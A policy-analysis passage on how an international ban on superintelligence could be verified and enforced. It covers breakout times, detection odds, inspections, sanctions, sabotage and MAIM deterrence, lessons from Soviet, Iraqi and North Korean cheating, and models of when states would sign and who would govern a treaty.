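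If he is right, the relaxed treatment of existing models would no longer be safe. The draft treaty would still allow stricter treatment, because it requires operators to switch chips off whenever inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing. But until filters and lists of approved models work reliably, many of the chips that now run ordinary AI services might have to stay off.

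## What would be done about a violation

Finding a forbidden project is useful only if other states can stop it before it produces something dangerous. Enforcement therefore depends on a simple condition:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from starting a forbidden project to reaching a dangerous system. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means how long a country would take to make enough uranium or plutonium for one bomb. Physicists know roughly how much material a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so for AI, analysts can only calculate the time needed to reach a chosen amount of training computation.

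### How long a violator would need

If a government hid 10,000 H100-equivalents and ran them at half speed, it would reach MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take between seven and eight months. More chips would shorten both times proportionally.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years |
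| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7½ months |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |

No international procedure is likely to interrupt a training run that lasts two days. Once the run is over, bombing the data centre would achieve little, because a model with a trillion weights could be carried away on a portable drive.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would probably not be a superintelligence, since companies trained models with more compute in 2025. The low threshold can therefore give other states time to respond, because a much larger run may still be months away when they learn that a project has crossed it. A violator with 10,000 chips would not reach 10^26 FLOP until the eighth month, so other states could take four months to notice and three to act. Better algorithms shorten this time. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a project that began a year later with as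 many chips could match the same run in 23 days.

A government that cheated openly could move faster still, because it would already have large data centres and would only have to expel the inspectors. If a tenth of China's estimated 2.7 million H100-equivalents could work together, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in under nine days, and the United States has far more chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on verification and political will to make up for losing that delay. This is a large concession, because it leaves the best-equipped states with the shortest breakout times.

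### The odds of catching a secret project

If the chance of discovering a project in any one year is *p*, the chance that it stays hidden for *n* years is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a secret three-year project has a 30 percent chance of being detected each year, it has a 34 percent chance (0.7^3) of going undetected to the end. If other states need six months to respond, they have to find it within the first two and a half years, and the chance that they miss it rises to 41 percent. If three governments each ran such a project, the chance that at least one would stay hidden for all three years is 72 percent.

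The formula also assumes that the chance of discovery is the same every year, which overstates the inspectors' chances over several years. A project that survives its first year is probably well hidden. Suppose that half of all secret projects are careless, with a 60 percent chance of discovery each year, and that the other half are so well hidden that nobody ever finds them. The average chance of discovery in the first year is still 30 percent, but 53 percent of the projects now survive for three years.

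These odds might still deter a government. Few leaders would start a project with a two-in-three chance of exposure if exposure meant ruin. So deterrence depends heavily on what other states would do about a violation.

### Questions, inspections and sanctions

The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out the most detailed series of escalating responses. First, a member that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the suspected member has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. This step would clear up honest mistakes, such as a company miscounting its training compute, but it would also give a guilty government five days to clear out the site of the violation.

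In urgent cases, a member could request an immediate inspection, which would require credible evidence and a majority vote of the treaty agency's council. The host would then have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. The council could order at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country unless it voted to change the limit. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, so the agency would keep lists of people both sides had already accepted. Without those lists, a government could argue about names until its training run was over. Members would have no legal ground for refusing an inspection, because they would have agreed to inspections by joining, but states outside the treaty could refuse.

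If the council decides that a member has broken the treaty, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions. Governments are mostly free to stop trading with a country, freeze its assets and refuse visas to its officials, although trade agreements set some limits. Only the UN Security Council can require every country to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such a decision.

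Sanctions take time to work and require other countries' cooperation. A government that expects to have a superintelligence in eight months can endure a trade embargo for that long. Cutting off its supply of chips is more targeted, but the project can still use the chips it already has. A cutoff works best early, while the violator is still filling its data centre. Even then, stopping a foreign ship carrying chips on the high seas generally requires the consent of the country whose flag it flies or the authority of the Security Council.

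This draft would make it hard for a member to escape its obligations by leaving the treaty. The member would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and spend the year handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. An honest state might do this, but one that wanted to build a superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first.

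### Sabotage and armed force

When other measures fail, or there is no time for them, the draft allows what it calls Protective Actions. Members could sabotage an AI project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy them by military force. Any member could do this to any country, including one that never signed, but would need credible evidence that someone was trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not seize territory or overthrow the government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

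The draft broadens these powers by counting unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A laboratory that trained a weather model with slightly too much compute would therefore meet that part of the test, and only the requirements of necessity and proportion could then rule out an air strike. MIRI's later text, by Scher and colleagues, is vaguer. Its coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project.

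Most governments accept that existing international law applies to cyberattacks, but they disagree about when espionage or interference becomes a use of force. The clearest case is an attack that physically destroys machines. Many lawyers regard the Stuxnet worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, as a use of force. Corrupting a training run without damaging any equipment would be harder to classify, though it could still violate the target state's sovereignty.

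The rules on open attacks are much clearer. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two accepted exceptions. The first is that the Security Council can authorise force against a threat to international peace. It has wide freedom to decide what counts as a threat, so it could in principle include a training run. But no permanent member would vote for an attack on its own data centres.

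States may also defend themselves. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on this article, though its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. The usual test goes back to the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time for deliberation.

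A training run doesn't fit this test well, because it isn't an attack and its operators may sincerely believe that it will harm nobody. Most lawyers reject the wider claim that a state may use force to prevent a danger that might arise later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack unanimously. In 2002 the American government claimed a broad right to act early, but few others accepted it. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, waiting until an attack was imminent would be absurd, and supporters of a ban can fairly argue that the law should change, but not that it already has.

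A treaty could help a little by having its members consent in advance to attacks on their own illegal projects. Lawyers dispute whether a government can give such consent and whether it could withdraw it after missiles were launched. Members can't consent on behalf of countries that never joined, and the UN Charter overrides the treaty where the two conflict.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they have strong reasons to. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side strikes because the other would strike back.

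The argument is that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons, and no rival would trust its promise not to. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would suffer too. They would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Every leading state would expect this, so none would bid for dominance.

The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for thousands of AI systems carrying out AI research without human help.

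*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a formula that helps to explain why a race for superintelligence would need a special deterrent. In a nuclear stand-off, let *V* be what an attacker gains by disarming its rival, *π* the chance that a first strike succeeds, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails. Leaving out the cost of the attack itself, a first strike pays only if

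*V* > (1 − *π*) × *D* / *π*.

If a strike has a 10 percent chance of success and failure would bring retaliation that does the attacker 100 units of harm, the prize has to be worth more than 900 units to justify the strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the loser of a race for superintelligence would have no means of striking back, so nothing comparable discourages a state from going first. MAIM is an attempt to create that deterrent by punishing a state before it reaches superintelligence.

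### Would the threat work?

Critics object first that nobody would know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a rival could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, adds in the institute's essay *Refining MAIM* that waiting to attack until research is automated would be dangerously late. The same systems that write ordinary software could switch to improving themselves, and might succeed before anyone reacted.

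Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to Hendrycks's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They write that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would be long enough to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while even a foreign company's own managers might disagree about how much of its research is automated.

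A rival might also hide its project or spread it over many sites. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers) focuses on how little one state can see of another's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier projects need enormous, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, and that most AI companies have such poor security that a capable state can find out what they are doing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* agrees that the United States probably couldn't keep its AI projects secret from China. But it notes that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might not feel threatened even if they could see everything.

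Threatening to attack or sabotage big data centres may not deter violations for long. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better hardware and distributed training will eventually make such sites unnecessary. They also worry that if companies improve their security enough to stop hacking and covert sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left.

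Then there is the question of whether sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, whose critique Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state which gives up its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. It might as well try. A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds, *V* the value of winning, and *K* whatever a sabotaged state loses beyond what it would have lost by stopping voluntarily. Racing is a bad bet only if

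*s* > *V* / (*V* + *K*).

If winning is worth ten times as much as *K*, sabotage has to succeed more than 91 percent of the time. If *K* is zero, even near-certain sabotage isn't enough.

Success rates that high look out of reach. Developers who notice that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. According to MIRI's David Abecassis, even Stuxnet probably hit only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese players constantly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. To make the threat strong enough, attackers would have to raise *K* by hitting things the other side values more than its AI, and that means a wider war.

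Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop a determined state. A rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and if it kept fortifying them despite every warning, it would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but a ban on superintelligence has to do more than delay its development.

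The most frightening objection is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible, since a country's AI industry offers hundreds of targets and neither side could hit them all without nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either power going to war over something that looks harmless, but they don't rule it out. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state that could see its rival's AI improving explosively might do the same.

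Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that frightened governments will consider attacking each other's AI projects whether or not anyone has named the strategy, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives them a chance to stop. They are right that the danger exists anyway, but it doesn't follow that publicising the threats reduces it. A government that expects an attack may hide its project or move faster, and either response would leave its rivals with less time to think.

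### Deterrence with and without a treaty

MAIM is meant to stop one state from getting far ahead, whereas a treaty ban would forbid any state to advance towards superintelligence. Two rivals that advanced side by side might therefore never trigger MAIM, although both could lose control.

A treaty also moves the trigger for a response to an earlier and more visible point. An inspector can establish that a building contains 5,000 undeclared chips, while a spy may never learn how autonomous a foreign research system is. Abecassis recommends that MAIM itself move its red lines to the manufacture of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres. A state that crossed such a line would still have much to do before it had a dangerous system.

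A treaty would also reduce false alarms, because a government that sees a suspicious building could ask what is inside and have inspectors check, rather than guess. Refusing an inspection would itself be a violation, which would make it easier to persuade other countries to impose sanctions. If a government eventually attacked, it could at least cite a rule that the target country had accepted.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard a voluntary halt as unenforceable, and deterrence and a ban depend on each other here. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the threat of sabotage could push wary governments into accepting inspections, which could eventually supplement each country's own spying and sabotage. Abecassis notes that states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but the plan relies on the threat to obtain the inspections. This problem could be overcome, since governments have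 sometimes accepted inspections under pressure, but doing so would probably take threats against something other than secret AI projects, such as trade.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes removing the need for these threats by making the United States resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough, much as submarines let a nuclear power survive a first strike. This would calm leaders who fear domination, but it offers no protection if the superintelligence escapes everyone's control.

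### What happened when states cheated before

The Soviet Union co-sponsored the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 with no provision for inspectors. At about the same time, the Soviet government secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States demanded an explanation the following year, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat, a story that some Western scientists believed.

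Britain and the United States learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention allowed members to complain to the Security Council, but none complained about the Soviet Union, which had a veto there, and none imposed a penalty that came close to matching the offence. Western governments instead pressed Moscow in private, and a later agreement on mutual visits broke down within a few years.

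A programme with a 30 percent chance of exposure each year would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting fourteen years. The Soviet case shows that a secret can survive with thousands of people in on it. The anthrax leak gave a strong hint after four years, but a strong hint isn't enough if the suspect has a cover story and nobody can go and look. A single case that may have been lucky doesn't prove that the real odds of exposure are lower than 30 percent a year, especially since the leak had come close to revealing the programme.

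During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared and reported nothing amiss. Meanwhile Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a site where the inspectors were working. The inspectors had no power to search buildings that Iraq hadn't declared. Historians still argue about whether Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor had slowed Iraq's nuclear programme or driven Iraq to build a larger one in secret.

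Weapons inspectors gained broad powers in Iraq because it had lost a war over something other than its weapons. After a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and let inspectors go almost anywhere. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep one team away from a convoy of enrichment equipment, and officials held another team in a car park for four days. Even so, the inspectors uncovered the nuclear programme within months and dismantled it. The biological programme took longer. Iraq admitted to it only in 1995, and revealed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August.

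Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. They found no active weapons programmes, but the American and British governments did not believe that Iraq had disarmed, and invaded in March 2003. Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, and American investigators concluded that it had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Iraq therefore illustrates both possible mistakes, since inspectors missed a real programme and governments later went to war over an imaginary one. The second mistake would be especially easy to make with AI, because a country can't show inspectors that no copy of a model exists on any drive in the country the way it can show them a dismantled reactor.

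The response to North Korea's nuclear program failed even though detection worked. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors under it only in 1992. Within months, their samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it claimed, and satellite pictures showed what looked like hidden waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors into the sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

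The American government considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon in 1994, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. Instead, the two governments made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Years of Security Council sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

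Other governments had fourteen years between the first evidence that North Korea was cheating and its first nuclear test, about twenty times as long as 10,000 hidden chips would need to reach 10^26 FLOP. The deal with North Korea probably delayed the test by several years. But other governments always had a reason to put off using force, because even a poor country with old artillery could do too much damage in return. That reason would be far stronger against China or the United States.

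## Which states would have to join, and who would decide

No coalition could safely force a ban on the United States or China, so both would have to agree to it. Epoch AI estimates that the two countries have received about 82 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022. Based on Stanford's total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 18 percent is still about 3 million, enough for three hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

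### Why stopping alone buys little time

A company that stops alone loses customers and influence while its rivals carry on. Anthropic, a leading AI company, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

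Under the new condition, Anthropic no longer promises to stop when it is level with its competitors, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. The condition is understandable, since a pause by one of several equal competitors would hardly delay anything. But if every company followed the same rule, nobody in a close race would pause. A law that stopped all of them at once would remove the problem, at least within one country.

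Countries face the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next competitor would need six months to catch up if America paused alone, and a couple of years if America and China paused together. They want the time for alignment research, which they think could take decades, and they doubt that even five years would be enough. If the research took ten years, America's pause would cover a twentieth of it and the joint pause about a fifth.

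A ban that only some countries joined might make things worse, because the most careful developers would stop while the most reckless continued. In a post, MIRI lists other ways that countries outside its proposed agreement could undermine it. So few people can advance frontier AI that a handful of emigrants could make a big difference to a project abroad. Companies outside the agreement could undercut companies that pay to comply, which would then lobby their own governments to leave. A member could also move its forbidden research to a country where inspectors have no right to go.

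MIRI nevertheless thinks a ban could work without every country. Its coalition would need the United States and China, the countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, and any others with very large numbers of AI chips. Countries outside the coalition could then not buy new chips, and their old ones would wear out. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere, so an engineer could not escape the law by moving abroad.

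A coalition of chip-owning countries would probably be enough for some years. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would be enough permanently, because they expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Almost every country would then have to take part.

### What would bring other countries in

Many countries would give up little by joining, because they have no prospect of building a superintelligence. MIRI proposes to reward them with access to the coalition's monitored computing clusters for approved uses, and with technical help for poorer members. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined, rests on a similar bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons get help with nuclear energy.

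The rewards would matter most to countries that need computing power and can't easily buy it. They would matter less to rich countries with their own data centres, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These countries would have to put their chips under foreign inspection in return for access to computing power they already have. But they depend on American chips, so Washington could put heavy pressure on them to join.

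The first states to join a ban would have the most outsiders to watch and the fewest partners to share the burden, so states would have a reason to join late. MIRI hopes the United States and China would carry most of this early burden.

A treaty also needs a rule for when it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology. That protects each of them from being bound while a rival is not, but it also gives each one a veto. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force, and the missing states include the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Miotti's 2023 draft would avoid this by taking effect after two ratifications. That is quick, but it would be pointless if neither state was a major AI developer. A sensible rule might require ratification by the United States, China and the main chip-making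 countries, and let everyone else join later.

After a president signed a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would still have to consent before the United States could join. In 1999 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got only 48 votes, with 51 against. A president could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor could cancel it just as easily. China would therefore have good reason to ask whether it was being offered a treaty or an executive agreement.

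### When a ban is better than racing

The usual objection to a worldwide ban is that no government would sign, because racing is in its interest whatever the others do. A small calculation helps show when that is true.

Suppose a government is choosing between an open race and a ban that its only rival would also sign. Count its own safe victory as 1 and the rival's as 0. A ban that holds is worth *b*, somewhere between the two, and a catastrophe for everyone is worth −*H*. Let

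- *w* be the government's chance of winning the race
- *c* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it
- *u* be the chance that the rival signs, cheats unseen and builds it first

Racing is worth (1 − *c*) × *w* − *c* × *H*. Signing is worth (1 − *u*) × *b* − *u* × *c* × *H*, because a successful cheat might also lose control. The ban is therefore the better choice if

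(1 − *u*) × (*b* + *c* × *H*) > (1 − *c*) × *w*.

The table applies this to a government that thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning (*w* = 0.6) and values a lasting ban at 0.4. Each entry is the highest chance of unseen cheating at which the government would still sign.

| Chance of losing control (*c*) | If *H* = 1 | If *H* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never signs | Never signs |
| 5% | Never signs | 37% |
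| 10% | Never signs | 61% |
| 15% | 7% | 73% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |

With *H* = 10, a government that puts the risk of losing control at 1 percent would race even if inspections were perfect, while one that puts it at 10 percent would sign even if it expected the rival to cheat successfully more often than not. If inspectors had a 30 percent chance each year of finding a secret three-year project, they would miss it or find it too late 41 percent of the time. Even if the rival was certain to attempt such a project, a government would still sign if it put the risk above about 6 percent.

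Beliefs about the size of the catastrophe matter as much as its probability. A leader who sees the catastrophe as a very bad defeat (*H* = 1) needs to be convinced that the risk is high and the inspections are excellent. A leader who takes extinction seriously might choose *H* = 100, and would then accept a 58 percent chance of unseen cheating to avoid a 1 percent risk. These values are invented, but they show that two governments could read the same intelligence reports and reasonably make opposite choices.

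A ban is also attractive to a government that expects to lose. If its chance of winning is only 20 percent, it would sign at a 1 percent risk and *H* = 10 as long as the chance of cheating was below 60 percent. The leading country, currently the United States, is therefore usually harder to persuade.

### When a government would keep its word

A government might prefer a ban to a race and still be tempted to sign and then cheat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model that temptation. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both make the same choice, a state with a lead of Δ wins with probability

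1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)),

where *σ* measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and how hard it is to build. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies the odds of winning by e^(*c*/*σ*). If *c* is 0.15 and *σ* is 0.1, that is a factor of about 4.5, so a state that was level with its rival goes from a 50 percent chance of winning to 82 percent.

For equal rivals in a contest where the winner takes everything, their formula simplifies. A state whose rival has paused will also pause only if

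*H* ≥ (1 − e^(−*c*/*σ*)) / (2*c*) − 1,

which comes to 1.6 with these values. A state whose rival is racing will pause only if *H* is at least 8.9. If both governments put *H* below 1.6, they race. If both put it above 8.9, they pause, whatever they expect the other to do. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same and race if it didn't. Inspections would be most useful here, since they could supply the missing trust.

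Restraint is easier when there is less to lose by coming second. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling *σ*, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, also lowers them, to 0.8 and 2.2. Governments might therefore find it easier to agree on a pause if they listened to sceptics such as Newport, who think superintelligence may be impossible.

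In the model, racing isn't automatically the rational choice, which helps answer people who call a ban impossible in principle. The model is less useful for predicting whether this ban would last, because it has no term for undetected cheating, and in it a state that pauses can still win the race later, safely. A real ban might postpone that victory for decades. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single player, although they acknowledge that politicians care about the next election. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

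They argue that governments increasingly believe the danger is serious, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's order on AI safety that year. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Concern has probably grown among scientists and the public, but at least one of the two governments that matter most has moved in the opposite direction.

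### Who would run it

States that agreed to a ban would still have to decide who could change the limits, order an inspection or accuse a member of cheating. The table compares four possible arrangements, two of which exist for nuclear and chemical weapons.

| Body | Who votes | Who can block a decision | Who inspects | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council in the draft treaty | The two countries at first, by consensus | Either of them | Inspectors from both countries, coordinated by a technical body | New limits at once, for 30 days; urgent inspections within 24 hours |
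| International Atomic Energy Agency | A board of 35 states, usually by simple majority | No single state, but a permanent member of the Security Council can veto UN penalties | The agency's own staff | Some visits at 24 hours' notice; disputes can take years |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate | A council of 41 states, by two-thirds on matters of substance | No single state; 31 members can stop a challenge inspection | The organisation's own staff | Access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival |
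| Coalition of middle powers | Members, who agree on penalties in advance | No superpower outside the coalition | At first, mainly members' intelligence services | Penalties meant to follow automatically |

**The US–China council.** Scher and colleagues give the United States and China control of the council because no agreement could work without them, and because a small council can decide quickly. It could admit more members later, or let other states join its debates without voting. A technical body under the council would do the daily work. Its director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once, but the council could end the appointment at any time. Council members would pay all the costs.

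Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing, on site, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. That should give each country confidence in what the other is doing. It also means that inspectors from either country could hold up a hospital's diagnostic model in the other. The draft allows exemptions for medicine and self-driving cars, but either government could veto those too.

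The consensus requirement is a more serious problem when one of the two founders is the suspect. The council has to approve challenge inspections, so on a plain reading China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting each country continue its own intelligence work. But an American accusation based on secret sources would persuade few other governments, and independent inspectors are supposed to solve that problem.

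Deadlock would also loosen the ban. The director-general could lower the compute threshold immediately if it became dangerous, but both members would have to approve the change for it to last beyond 30 days. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year and the two can't agree for a year, a run at the threshold of 10^24 FLOP will match one that took 10^25 a year earlier. A country that wanted more powerful AI would only have to keep voting against a lower threshold. One remedy would be to lower the threshold automatically on a fixed schedule unless both countries voted to stop the reduction.

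Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it would have no seat because China would not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan declares itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a member and admits inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. That arrangement has worked for decades, but Taiwan has never been the main supplier of nuclear material. It might want more than a similar arrangement offers in return for letting a council that includes China control its most important industry.

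In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed **an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)**, and Miotti notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea that year. No country can veto the IAEA board's decisions. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. IAEA inspectors don't work for any single government, though a country can reject individual inspectors.

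The board can find a country in violation but has little power to punish it. It reports serious cases to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The process can also be very slow. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, the board declared Iran non-compliant in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The 52 months from revelation to sanctions were about seven times as long as 10,000 hidden H100s would need to perform 10^26 FLOP. Much of the delay was deliberate, because European governments were trying to negotiate a settlement with Iran, but governments would probably want to negotiate over AI too.

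**The chemical weapons inspectorate.** The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a better rule for challenge inspections than either of the others. Any of its 193 members can request one, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the US–China council, both founders must approve an inspection before it starts. Letting inspections go ahead unless the council votes to stop them would be the simplest improvement to the AI treaty. The country under inspection may still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, such as by covering equipment or limiting access to some rooms, and AI companies would certainly want the same right.

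Majority voting let this organisation overrule Russia in 2018, when its members voted by 82 to 24 to let it identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Russia stayed a member, partly because the stakes were modest. The United States might leave an AI treaty if other countries outvoted it on whether its largest companies could train a new model. Such a treaty may therefore need to let a majority start inspections but require the two big powers to agree on any change to the basic limits. No design both gives small countries a real say over the great powers and guarantees that the great powers stay.

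### Could middle powers start without them?

Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and other middle powers have influence but little hope of winning the race to superintelligence. If the race continues, they may end up relying on the goodwill of whichever superpower wins. Under a detailed plan from late 2025, they would form a coalition before either superpower agreed to anything. Their agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population.

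The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia would find it easier to meet a requirement for economic output than one for population. Together they produce around 30 percent of the world's output but have only about 9 percent of its people. To make up the population, they would need India, or several countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, and those countries might care more about getting access to AI than about stopping it.

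The coalition would define red lines for AI research and set a penalty for crossing each one in advance. Export controls would come first, followed by targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together, which would spread the harm from any retaliation among them. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence against a dangerous project, though any such claim faces legal difficulties. As more countries joined, staying outside would become more damaging, until a superpower might find it worthwhile to join and help isolate its rival. Members could then adopt a full inspection system like the one in the draft treaty.

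Middle powers have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the memory that AI chips need. If the Korean companies stopped supplying memory, chip production would suffer within months. Cutting off ASML's machines would take longer to have an effect, because factories already have many of them. Either step would also do great harm to some of the most valuable companies in those countries.

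Critics of the plan point out that the United States could threaten or bribe members one at a time. South Korea, for example, depends on American troops to deter North Korea, so it would find it very hard to join an embargo of the United States. The plan's defenders suggest that heavier penalties for members that defect might help, but they accept that the plan would still take deep conviction about the danger of superintelligence. The plan also works only if the coalition forms early, because a superpower that believed it was a year from total victory could put up with a year of economic isolation.

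Forethought, a research group, recommends that the same countries instead build factories, robots, batteries and chip plants that powerful AI will need, and that those with nuclear weapons keep the ability to strike back. With that leverage, they could press for guarantees that a future superintelligence would refuse to crush them. This plan would require less of the superpowers than a ban, but it assumes that somebody will be able to control what a superintelligence refuses to do, which advocates of a ban say nobody can currently do.

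### What governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced afterwards that the two countries would hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up a channel for reporting incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline.

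CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Despite its name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, including chatbots.

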